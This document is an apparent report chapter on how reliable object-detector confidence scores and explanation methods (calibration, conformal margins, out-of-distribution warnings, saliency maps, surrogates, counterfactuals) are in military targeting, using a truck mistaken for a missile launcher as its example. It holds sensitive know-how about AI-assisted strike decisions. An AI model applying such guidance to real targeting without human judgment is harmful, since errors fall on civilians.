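Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction to confidence scores on clear street scenes, then tested it in fog. The correction still helped, reducing the average gap between score and overlap from 18.5 points to 10, but the detector itself did much worse. Its combined error for missed objects, false alarms and misplaced boxes was 56.8 on clear scenes and 69.5 in fog, on a scale where 100 is the worst. On a separate collection of everyday photographs, the corrected scores were slightly less accurate than the raw ones. A correction that works under one change of conditions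 may therefore fail under another, and even when it works, the detector may be finding far fewer objects.

Missed objects are easy to overlook because they leave no boxes to examine. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of a detector trained on one set of driving scenes and run on another at a fixed threshold. Most of its errors on the new scenes were missed objects. As with the compressed ship detector, the scores of real objects can drop below the threshold, so the operator sees only a few high-scoring boxes. The paper adds that a threshold tuned on the old images does not guarantee anything about the share of objects missed in the new ones.

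A fall in the base rate can also spoil calibration. If launchers become ten times rarer relative to the vehicles that resemble them, a previously calibrated score of 0.75 corresponds to only a 23% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

Engineers normally need labelled images from the new conditions to recalibrate the scores, and a unit that has just moved is unlikely to have them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the model's accuracy on unlabelled new images and adjusting the scores to match. This could help in the first days of a deployment, but the adjusted scores can be no better than the estimate.

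### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time. It needs only the model's outputs, so engineers can use it with an opaque model. To put a 90% margin around one edge of a box, they would:

1. Collect labelled examples that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Run the model and record how many pixels separate each predicted edge from the true one.
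3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 4 pixels.
4. Allow 4 pixels on either side of that edge in every new detection.

In general, with n examples and an acceptable failure rate α, engineers take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which the examples arrived makes no difference.

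A box without margins often cuts off part of the object. In tests for aircraft landing systems, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) found that very few predicted boxes contained the whole runway.

Any of a box's four edges can cut off part of the object. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a 90% guarantee for each edge therefore guarantees only 60% for the whole box (100% minus four times 10%). In its tests on driving scenes, 69% to 75% of objects were actually fully inside the box. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole box requires 97.5% for each edge, which means wider margins. These enlarge small boxes proportionally more. If a pixel covers 50 centimetres, a car is nine pixels long, and 4 extra pixels at each end nearly double the length of its box. Ries and colleagues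 made the boxes somewhat smaller by widening the margins only where the model estimated more noise. On one dataset, this raised the overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%, but lowered the share of objects fully inside from 75% to 72%.

The same method can produce a set of possible labels. A screen might then show "T-72 or T-90", so that a targeting officer can see that the type of tank is uncertain. Long lists would be less helpful. With a 99% target on driving scenes, one version of the method averaged 1.8 labels per object and another averaged 3.5.

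*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to the whole detector, including the score threshold. Operators could easily misread the guarantee for the threshold step, which concerns whether the software kept enough boxes for the number of objects in the picture. Two boxes on one truck could therefore make up for having none on the truck beside it. On everyday photographs, holding this risk to 2% meant keeping an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image.

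Conformal guarantees are also averages over all cases. If one vehicle in nine is a launcher, 90% coverage overall could mean 95% for other vehicles and 50% for launchers. Calibrating each class separately solves this, but each class then needs enough labelled examples, at least 39 for 97.5% coverage.

The guarantee depends on new images resembling those used to set the margins. Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on one collection of driving scenes and set its margins using labelled examples from another. On that second collection, 69% to 72% of objects lay fully inside the enlarged boxes, almost the same as before. The experiment gives no evidence that margins from the first collection would have held. A unit could restore the guarantee in the same way with local labelled images, even if the detector learned from images of somewhere else.

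### Letting the system decline to answer

Developers can also let a system abstain, which means that it gives no answer below a minimum score and passes the case to a person. A higher minimum usually reduces errors and leaves more cases unanswered. For the 1,000 boxes in the calibration example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Minimum score | Boxes answered | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
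| 0.3 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 25% |

Abstention depends on the order of the scores, so it can work even if their values are badly calibrated. Methods that correct the scores keep that order, or nearly so, and would therefore hardly improve the trade-off between errors and abstentions. To reduce errors further, developers need a signal that better separates right boxes from wrong ones.

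Hu and colleagues tested one such signal for position. Their detector produces a spread of possible positions for each edge of a box, and boxes with narrow spreads tended to be accurate. When they kept only the 10% of boxes with the narrowest spreads, the average overlap with the true object rose from 82% to 95%. All of these boxes already matched real objects, so the result supports using the spread to choose boxes for measuring a position, but does not show that the spread can filter out false alarms.

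With a minimum confidence score of 0.9, a person would still have to examine the 800 of the 1,000 boxes for which the system gave no answer, including most of the difficult ones. The screen should mark these boxes, because if the software hides them, a possible launcher looks the same as empty ground.

### Warnings about unfamiliar images

A model can give high confidence scores to images unlike any in its training data, so engineers look for other signs that an image is unfamiliar. They call this out-of-distribution detection.

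One approach is to measure distance from the training data. Just before its final layer, a network has reduced each image or box to a list of numbers, its features, which we can write as f(x). Engineers store the features of the training examples and compare each new image with them:

distance = ‖f(x) − f(k-th nearest training example)‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance in hundreds of dimensions. If the distance is above a limit, the software issues a warning. Engineers might set the limit so that 95% of familiar images fall within it.

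Energy scores use the logits instead. The standard formula for turning the logits of several classes into probabilities, softmax, depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 8, 1 and 0 for truck, launcher and car give "truck" a probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 1, −6 and −7. The energy score also reflects how large the logits are:

energy = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K classes. The energy is −8 in the first case and −1 in the second. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so the second image is more likely to be unfamiliar, although its label has the same probability. Detectors that use a separate sigmoid for each class need an adapted formula.

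Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, is another sign that an image is unfamiliar. If five models score a box at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10, the average is 0.61. Five scores of about 0.6 would give about the same average but suggest an ambiguous picture, while the wide split suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Ensembles need more computation than a single model, because engineers have to train several models and run them all on every image. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the models can share a mistake. If every launcher in their shared training pictures stood on concrete, all five may respond to the concrete instead of the launcher.

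A simpler check, the image-quality gate, measures properties such as blur, brightness, cloud cover, pixel size and camera angle before detection, and holds back images outside the range that testers covered. A gate could catch sea spray on a lens or a drone flying lower than in any test. Operators can read its rules and compare them with the test record, which they can't do with a distance in feature space. But the gate will still pass a sharp, well-lit picture of an unknown vehicle.

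To test such warnings, researchers treat one collection of images as familiar and mix in unfamiliar images from others. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, lists the two usual measures. AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the other measure, researchers set the warning threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then calculate the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Suppose that share is 40%, and 100 of 10,000 tiles are unfamiliar. The software would correctly flag 60 tiles, wrongly flag 495, and miss 40 unfamiliar ones. Only about one warning in nine would be right, and analysts might soon start to ignore them.

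The survey also separates far cases, such as pictures of house numbers given to a model trained on animals and vehicles, from near cases, which are new classes that resemble familiar ones. Near cases, such as a new launcher variant, a civilian truck with a similar outline, or a decoy, matter more in targeting. Training makes a network insensitive to many differences between trucks, so its features for an unfamiliar truck may lie very close to those for familiar ones.

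There is little evidence on how well these warnings work for overhead imagery. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, finds that remote sensing has received relatively little attention and cites only a handful of studies, including one on radar images. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *RS-OOD* that existing methods and benchmarks suit remote sensing poorly because data are scarce and scenes contain structures at many scales. They report that their own method, which combines images with language and needs few labelled examples, outperformed earlier ones on several remote-sensing benchmarks. This is progress, but a method that outperforms weak alternatives may still miss too many unfamiliar images to be used in targeting.

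Warning about unfamiliar images is harder with object detectors. A satellite scene may contain forty familiar trucks and one vehicle of a new type. A warning about the whole scene would not identify the new vehicle, and a warning on each box would not help if the detector had drawn no box around it. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) criticised how researchers had tested such warnings for detectors.

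### What an operator should do with a score

Scores are most useful for deciding what to examine first, since this requires only that boxes with higher scores be right more often. Before using a score as a probability, an operator should look up how often boxes with the same label and a similar score were right in conditions like today's. In the calibration example, launcher boxes with scores around 0.95 were right 55 times out of 100, which is enough to justify sending another sensor but not to justify a strike. If nobody has tested the model in conditions like today's, the operator can still use the scores to order the review, though with less confidence, but should not treat them as probabilities.

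Commanders should be careful with fixed rules such as "ignore anything below 0.8". According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the best threshold in one set of examples ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the detector and the dataset. A rule written for one version of a model can therefore let through many more errors, or hide many more targets, after retraining. A safer rule would set a required precision, and engineers would find the matching score for each new version.

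When the software warns that an image is unfamiliar, the operator should ignore the confidence score and judge the detection from the image and other sources. Lowering the score slightly would not be enough, because nobody knows how wrong the score is. The software can also miss unfamiliar images, so the lack of a warning is only weak reassurance.

Developers could help by replacing the confidence score on the screen with test results. Instead of "0.95", the launcher box could show "55 of 100 correct in tests, none of them in snow", which would give the operator the facts needed to decide what to check next.

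## How explanation methods work on image detections

Explanation methods are meant to show what in a picture led to the box on the operator's screen. Test records and confidence scores only help the operator estimate how often boxes like it are right. Researchers have developed and tested most explanation methods on civilian images such as medical scans and everyday photographs.

Suppose a satellite photographs a flatbed truck carrying a long steel water tank. The truck stands on a concrete pad and casts a long shadow. A detector draws a box around it with the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.95. The operator, who doesn't realize the label is wrong, would want to know whether the score came mostly from the shadow or the concrete, since neither is part of a launcher.

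### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. A heat map centred on the water tank would be plausible, because a tank on a truck looks much like a missile from above. But it would be unfaithful if the detector had responded to the concrete instead.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that come from the decision process itself from those that a separate procedure constructs afterwards by observing the model. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have been given. They would accept a merely plausible explanation for a household robot's surprising behavior, but they want the true reason when the purpose is to find faults or hold people accountable. Explanations used in a strike decision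 need to meet at least that standard. Most methods for explaining neural networks construct the explanation afterwards, so somebody has to test whether it is faithful to the model.

### Gradient-based maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a model's output. One way to make the map is to calculate gradients, which measure how much the model's "launcher" score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map.

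Grad-CAM, a widely used method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies gradients to a late stage of the network instead of to the pixels. By that stage, the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values where the image contains a certain pattern. The software then does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last layer that still preserves positions.
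2. It takes the raw launcher score y and calculates how y would change with each cell of each feature map.
3. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives every map one weight.
4. It multiplies the maps by their weights, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero.

In symbols:

α_k = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over all cells (i, j) of ∂y ÷ ∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, sum over all k of α_k × A_k(i, j))

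Suppose one feature map responds to long cylinders and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to open truck beds and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the method's last step turns into zero. The operator therefore sees a coloured patch over the cylindrical tank but no sign that the truck bed counted against the launcher label.

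Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Its main weakness for overhead imagery is that its maps are coarse. The networks in the original paper had grids of 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels of the image. If a pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, a cell is 8 metres wide and a 12-metre truck spans a cell and a half. Such a map could show that the model used the truck rather than a shed 40 metres away, but it could hardly separate the truck from the shadow beside it.

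Selvaraju and colleagues also designed the method mainly for models that give a whole picture one label. When Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues applied it to a detector, it highlighted every object of a similar category instead of explaining one box (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020). Later gradient methods such as ODAM produce a separate map for each detection (*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026). All these gradient methods need access to the network's internals, which a contractor may not give.

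### Masking parts of the image

Masking methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. They hide parts of the image, run the model again and record how the output changes. In the simplest version, the software slides a grey square across the image and records where the launcher score drops. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaced the square with thousands of random masks. D-RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2020) adapts this to detectors.

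A detector is harder to explain than a classifier because it outputs many candidate boxes, which move or disappear when the image changes. D-RISE therefore measures whether any box in the masked image still resembles the original one. For the truck, it would work like this:

1. The software makes 5,000 masks. For each, it fills a grid of 16 by 16 cells at random, keeping each cell visible with a probability of 0.5, then stretches the grid over the image with soft edges and a random offset.
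2. It runs the detector on all 5,000 masked images and collects the candidate boxes.
3. It compares each candidate with the original launcher box.
4. It gives each mask a weight equal to the similarity of the best-matching candidate.
5. It multiplies the masks by their weights and adds them up. Areas that were visible whenever the launcher box survived become bright.

The similarity in step 3 is a product of three numbers:

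similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

Some detectors output objectness, an estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. A candidate's score is the product of its overlap, class similarity and objectness, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.36. A box in the right place but labelled "shed" therefore scores close to zero, as does a box labelled "launcher" somewhere else.

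On a high-end graphics processor of the time, this took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 seconds for another, however many boxes needed explaining. Even with the faster detector, an explanation would take nearly all of the 72 seconds per decision that the 18th Airborne Corps' goal allowed. Newer hardware is faster, but D-RISE still suits a disputed detection better than routine review. The grid is also too coarse. If it were stretched over a tile of 1,024 pixels, each cell would cover 32 metres of ground. The operator would need a finer grid, which requires more masks, or a smaller crop around the truck, which removes some of the surroundings she wants to test.

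D-RISE can explain a box that the detector never drew. If a radar report places a launcher where the detector shows nothing, the operator can draw a box there and use D-RISE to map the parts of the image that support it. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. The model had picked up useful evidence but lost the object at a later step. An empty map would have suggested that it had never learned the relevant features. When a detector labeled a television as a microwave, they compared the maps for the two labels, and the difference suggested that the surroundings had caused the error. An operator could compare the maps for "launcher" and "truck" in the same way.

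The best evidence that such maps can expose a bad cue comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted one. They put a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in a training set, then trained a detector on those images. Moving the dot away from a hydrant at test time could make the detector report a hydrant on empty background, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. Averaging the maps for all hydrants also produced a bright corner. Developers could use such averages to check whether a launcher detector relies on concrete before deployment. But the researchers knew about the dot, and an analyst who didn't might not guess what a bright corner meant.

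Masking has its own weakness because the software has to put something in place of what it hides. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a model that finds floodwater in satellite radar images, where still water looks dark. When they filled the hidden patches with the darkest value in the data, the maps marked mostly dry land as important, because each patch resembled new water. When they used the average brightness of land instead, water supported the prediction in some types of scene and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each patch produced maps that highlighted shorelines. The same model and image could therefore yield contradictory explanations depending on the fill. In the truck example, the detector might treat a grey patch over the tank as more concrete, and the score might drop or rise for that reason.

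### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the opaque one for small variations of a single image. The best-known method, LIME, divides the picture into patches of similar colour, greys out random combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. For the truck, the formula might be:

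score ≈ 0.10 + 0.45 × (tank visible) + 0.30 × (shadow visible) + 0.10 × (cab visible)

Each "visible" term is 1 if the patch is shown and 0 if it is hidden. The operator sees a short list of patches with their contributions, which is easier to read than a heat map. SHAP, a related family of methods, calculates each patch's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other patches.

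A linear formula can mislead when patches affect the score only in combination. Suppose the score is 0.90 when the tank and the shadow are both visible and 0.10 otherwise. The linear formula that best fits the four combinations is −0.10 + 0.40 × (tank) + 0.40 × (shadow). It implies that hiding the shadow would reduce the score by 0.40, but when the tank is visible the true reduction is 0.80. The software can report how well the formula fits, and an operator should distrust the list when the fit is poor. Sheh and Monteath add that the only way to find where such an explanation differs from the model is to probe the model further.

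### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The software starts with the image and a target label, here "truck", and searches for a new image x′ that minimises:

difference between x and x′ + λ × penalty if the model does not label x′ "truck"

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours changing the label over keeping the image close to the original. The operator sees two pictures side by side, perhaps identical except that the tank is shorter in one.

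The smallest change to an image that flips a neural network's label is often a faint pattern of noise that people can't see, which would be useless as an explanation. Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, usually with a second model that generates pictures. The result then depends on both models, and if the generator was trained on few images of launchers, its edits may not be realistic.

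An analyst can avoid the second search by editing the image manually, for example by painting out the shadow or pasting the truck onto bare soil, and running the detector again. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.30 without the shadow, the shadow made a difference in this image, although a clumsy edit can also lower the score. This is the most practical of these methods for one disputed box, because the analyst chooses what to test and can repeat the test with several edits. It also gives some indication of how the model used a feature, while a saliency map, in Sheh and Monteath's terms, identifies only which features mattered.

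### Similar training examples

The software can also search the training set for the images most like the new one. It does this by comparing the network's features for each image, which is also how some warnings about unfamiliar images work. It then shows the operator the nearest examples with their labels. If the five nearest are all launchers on concrete pads, she has reason to suspect that the network is responding to the concrete. If one of them is clearly a water truck labeled "launcher", she has found a mistake in the training data.

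The model might have given the same answer without those five images, so their similarity does not prove that they influenced it. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a particular example had been left out of training, but the estimates can be unreliable for large networks. The training images may also be classified or held only by the contractor.

Training examples can still help to show what in a system's training led to a mistake, which a map of one image can't. Sheh and Monteath imagine an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its users would want to know which pixels mattered, and also what the system learned from that led to the mistake, since that may suggest where else it will make the same one.

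### Concepts and internal features

Concept-based methods explain an output in terms people choose, such as "tracked vehicle" or "long shadow". In TCAV, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, developers collect pictures with the concept and random pictures without it. They run both through the network and find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups. Then they measure how the launcher score changes when the values move a little in that direction:

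sensitivity = (gradient of the launcher score) · (concept direction)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The usual result is the share of launcher images with a positive sensitivity. If the figure for "long shadow" is 80%, the model tends to treat long shadows as evidence for launchers. This is useful to a developer before deployment, but it describes a class of images and does not explain why the model drew a box around a particular truck. The method also covers only concepts that somebody thought to test.

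Sparse autoencoders find features without a list of concepts chosen in advance. They are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People then name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders mainly on language models and have since applied them to vision models. For the truck, an analyst might see that the features "cylinder on vehicle" and "concrete apron" were active. Switching a feature off and running the rest of the network shows whether it affected the score, which is stronger evidence of the feature's role than its name.

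The autoencoder also learns from data, so distribution shift can affect both it and the detector. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites reports that autoencoder features did worse than simpler baselines on tasks with unfamiliar data. It proposes adjusting part of the explainer to the new data while leaving the model unchanged. A feature named "launcher tube" based on desert images may therefore need a new name for jungle images, or the autoencoder may need to be replaced.

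### Models built to be interpretable

Some researchers would rather replace the opaque model than explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article that urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes differ from it, because one that always matched would be the model itself. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, a user can't fully trust it in any given case. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records.

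For images, Rudin pointed to prototype networks, which her group had helped to develop. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new picture with a stored set of patches from training images and adds up the results:

score for a class = sum over its prototypes of (weight × similarity to the best-matching part)

With ProtoPNet, an operator would see a truck's tank beside a stored picture of a launch tube, and the points this match added to the classification score. The comparison is part of the network's calculation, not an explanation constructed afterwards. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet came within about four percentage points of the accuracy of comparable opaque networks. Concept bottleneck models instead predict named attributes such as "four axles" or "raised tube", then compute the label from them. An analyst who can see that the tube isn't raised can correct that attribute and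 watch the label change.

Critics reply that these models are less transparent than they look. An ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities in ProtoPNet, and researchers found in 2021 that image compression and faint noise could change which patches it treated as alike. The operator can see which patches the model matched but can't tell in what respect it found them similar. Attribute scores in a bottleneck model can also carry information that their names don't suggest. A truck 24 pixels long offers few parts to compare, whereas a bird in a close-up photograph has thousands of pixels on its head and wings alone.

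Another reply, close to Wood's view of trust, is that a good test record matters more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London noted in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew, because trials had established that they worked. This is a good argument where trials cover the conditions of use, but military detectors often lack such tests, and Rudin's case is stronger when they do. An interpretable detector would still be a poor replacement for an opaque one if it missed many more launchers or marked more civilian trucks, so a buyer should compare the two types on the same images before assuming that interpretability reduces accuracy.

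### Tests with scrambled networks

The best-known test of a map's faithfulness is to change the model and see whether the map changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change completely.

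When layers of the network were randomized, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized. The pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but a person looking at the map would have missed the difference.

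In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but some of the maps still outlined the handwritten digit in a way an analyst could mistake for a real explanation. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no training, produced images much like several of the saliency maps. For the truck, a crisp outline of the tank may therefore reflect only the tank's sharp edges.

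*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the test's outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on pictures that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tried four gradient methods on three detectors and found that the detector mattered more than the method. Guided backpropagation responded well to scrambling in one detector but left similar checkerboard patterns in another. Their randomisation test used only 15 images and relied partly on visual judgement, so its ranking of detectors is weak evidence. The study still gives a contractor reason to test each combination of method and detector separately.

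D-RISE passed a similar test because its maps became unintelligible when the model's weights were random. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on what the model learned, but the maps can still misrepresent what it learned.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests check whether the bright areas on the map affect the model's score. The software removes patches one at a time, starting with those marked most important on the map, and records the score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should drop early. Insertion tests instead start from an empty or blurred picture and restore the most important patches first, so a faithful map should produce an early rise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies both tests to breast scans.

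The usual summary is the area under the curve of the score against the share of the image removed or restored. If the score stays at 0.95 until half the picture is gone and then drops to zero, the deletion area is 0.475. If it drops to zero after the first 5%, the area is about 0.05. Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these averages for one detector on everyday photographs, using their similarity measure as the score:

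| Method | Brightest point lies on the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE did best on all three measures, though its lead over plain gradients on deletion is small. It also has an advantage in these tests because it builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, and the tests measure what happens when parts disappear. The first column measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since if a model relied on concrete, a faithful map should have its brightest point off the truck.

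A map that looks more precise can be less faithful to what the model used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and beyond. When the researchers masked everything outside the tight region, the model's confidence fell by 97% on average, because it had also been using the surroundings. An operator choosing by eye would probably have preferred the tight maps.

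The tests have the same weakness as masking methods. An image with patches deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange. Schlegel and Hänsch first deleted patches by adding noise, but their model classified the noisy areas as water regardless of what had been there. They then replaced the patches with a fill that imitated the opposite class. In this version of the test, maps made with the darkest fill did badly. In scenes with little water, the prediction often held up until 85% to 95% of the image was deleted. Maps made with the average brightness of land did much better on scenes with tiny patches of water, where accuracy collapsed within the first 10% of the image deleted. On other scenes, like the darkest-fill maps, they ranked land above the water that mattered. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its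 map for any one image is reliable.

Some measures of faithfulness give high scores to wrong explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing measures. It marks nearly the entire picture as important, so keeping only the marked part leaves the model's confidence almost unchanged. A stricter test, ROAR, removes the supposedly important pixels and retrains the model on the altered images, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better on this test than random choice. However, retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use whatever evidence remains.

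### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree, so an operator who runs two and trusts them when they agree will often be left without an answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. It also cites a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements at once.

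The same paper cautions against reading too much into disagreement between methods, because they often compute different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas a masking method measures the effect of removing a patch. If a truck's tank is so distinctive that slight brightening makes no difference, its gradient may be small even though hiding it would remove the detection box. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same reference for a "missing" feature. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since two methods that hide patches with the same grey fill can make the same mistake.

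In a 2022 study of chest X-rays, all seven saliency methods were significantly worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities. A poor match with radiologists may mean that the map is unfaithful to the model, or that the model used evidence a radiologist would ignore. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found that some methods scored well on faithfulness but poorly at locating the object. In that paper, RISE was one of two methods with the best balance of faithfulness, location and resistance to small changes in the image.

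### Explanations under distribution shift

An operator most needs an explanation when conditions have changed and earlier test results no longer apply. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that explanations for target-recognition detectors often get worse in those conditions.

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested how altering photographs affects explanations of detections by a model called GroundingDINO. They used a method that searches for the smallest set of image patches sufficient to support a detection. Its insertion score was 0.351 on ordinary photographs and 0.044 on photographs they had blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. Their own version, which favours patches that give stable results when the model's weights vary slightly, scored 0.373 and 0.088.

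These figures probably overstate the damage to the explanations. A less confident detector gives lower scores throughout an insertion test, even if the order of the patches is perfect. Deletion scores also fell, from 0.073 to 0.030 for the original method, which would normally count as an improvement. The example maps from a related test on birds are easier to interpret because they show that the selected patches became fragmented and included irrelevant background. None of the work cited here includes a similar test on military imagery, so a unit in new terrain would have to run its own, using local images of known objects.

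### What a map of the truck can reveal

Suppose the map for the truck is bright over the shadow and the concrete but dim over the vehicle. If the method has passed reasonable tests on this detector, the operator has learned that the score depends on things that would be there for any truck on that pad at that hour. She should discount the detection and look for features of the vehicle itself.

Using context isn't always a fault. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used the tap to find a sink, and human analysts use surroundings too. But the operator risks counting the same evidence twice. If the model used the concrete pad, and she then argues that the label must be right because launchers park on such pads, she adds no new evidence.

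Now suppose the map is bright over the water tank. The model used the right part of the picture but misclassified the tank as a missile. The map would look much the same if the object really were a missile, because it shows which pixels mattered but not how the model used them. Rudin illustrated this with a photograph of a husky, for which maps of the evidence for "husky" and for "flute" highlighted similar parts of the dog. A map can therefore give an operator reason to doubt a detection, but a map that highlights the expected place is only weak evidence that the detection is correct. To learn whether the object is a missile, the operator needs a sharper image, a different sensor or someone who knows the vehicle.

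### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Much of the military interest in these methods goes back to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded work from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. The intended users included intelligence analysts who need to know why software has flagged certain activity.

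Eleven teams in DARPA's programme developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA envisaged three technical strategies: models that are interpretable from the start, deep networks that produce explanations along with their answers, and simple models that imitate opaque ones. It set two problem areas, autonomous systems and data analysis. In the second, an analyst searches large collections of images and other media for items of interest. Work on images included saliency maps, combinations of heat maps and text, and network dissection, which matches individual units inside a network to recognisable things such as wheels. The programme also partly funded D-RISE.

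DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems but decided it would learn more from a wide range of tasks, so the methods were not ranked directly against each other. The psychology team failed to build a computational model of explanation and delivered descriptive models instead.

In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that it remained difficult to measure whether an explanation is effective. The programme's user studies involved about 12,700 people. DARPA had expected explainable models to be less accurate, but some systems performed better when their training included producing explanations. The retrospective, written by people who ran and evaluated the programme, presents this as a hopeful finding that may not apply in all cases.

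Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), a contractor's team, worked on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they reported that many of these agents seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain. Other armed forces also took up explainability, including Sweden's defence research agency and the Indian Navy in 2020. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, found no example of a country monitoring its progress towards explainable military systems.

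## Whether explanations help people catch wrong detections

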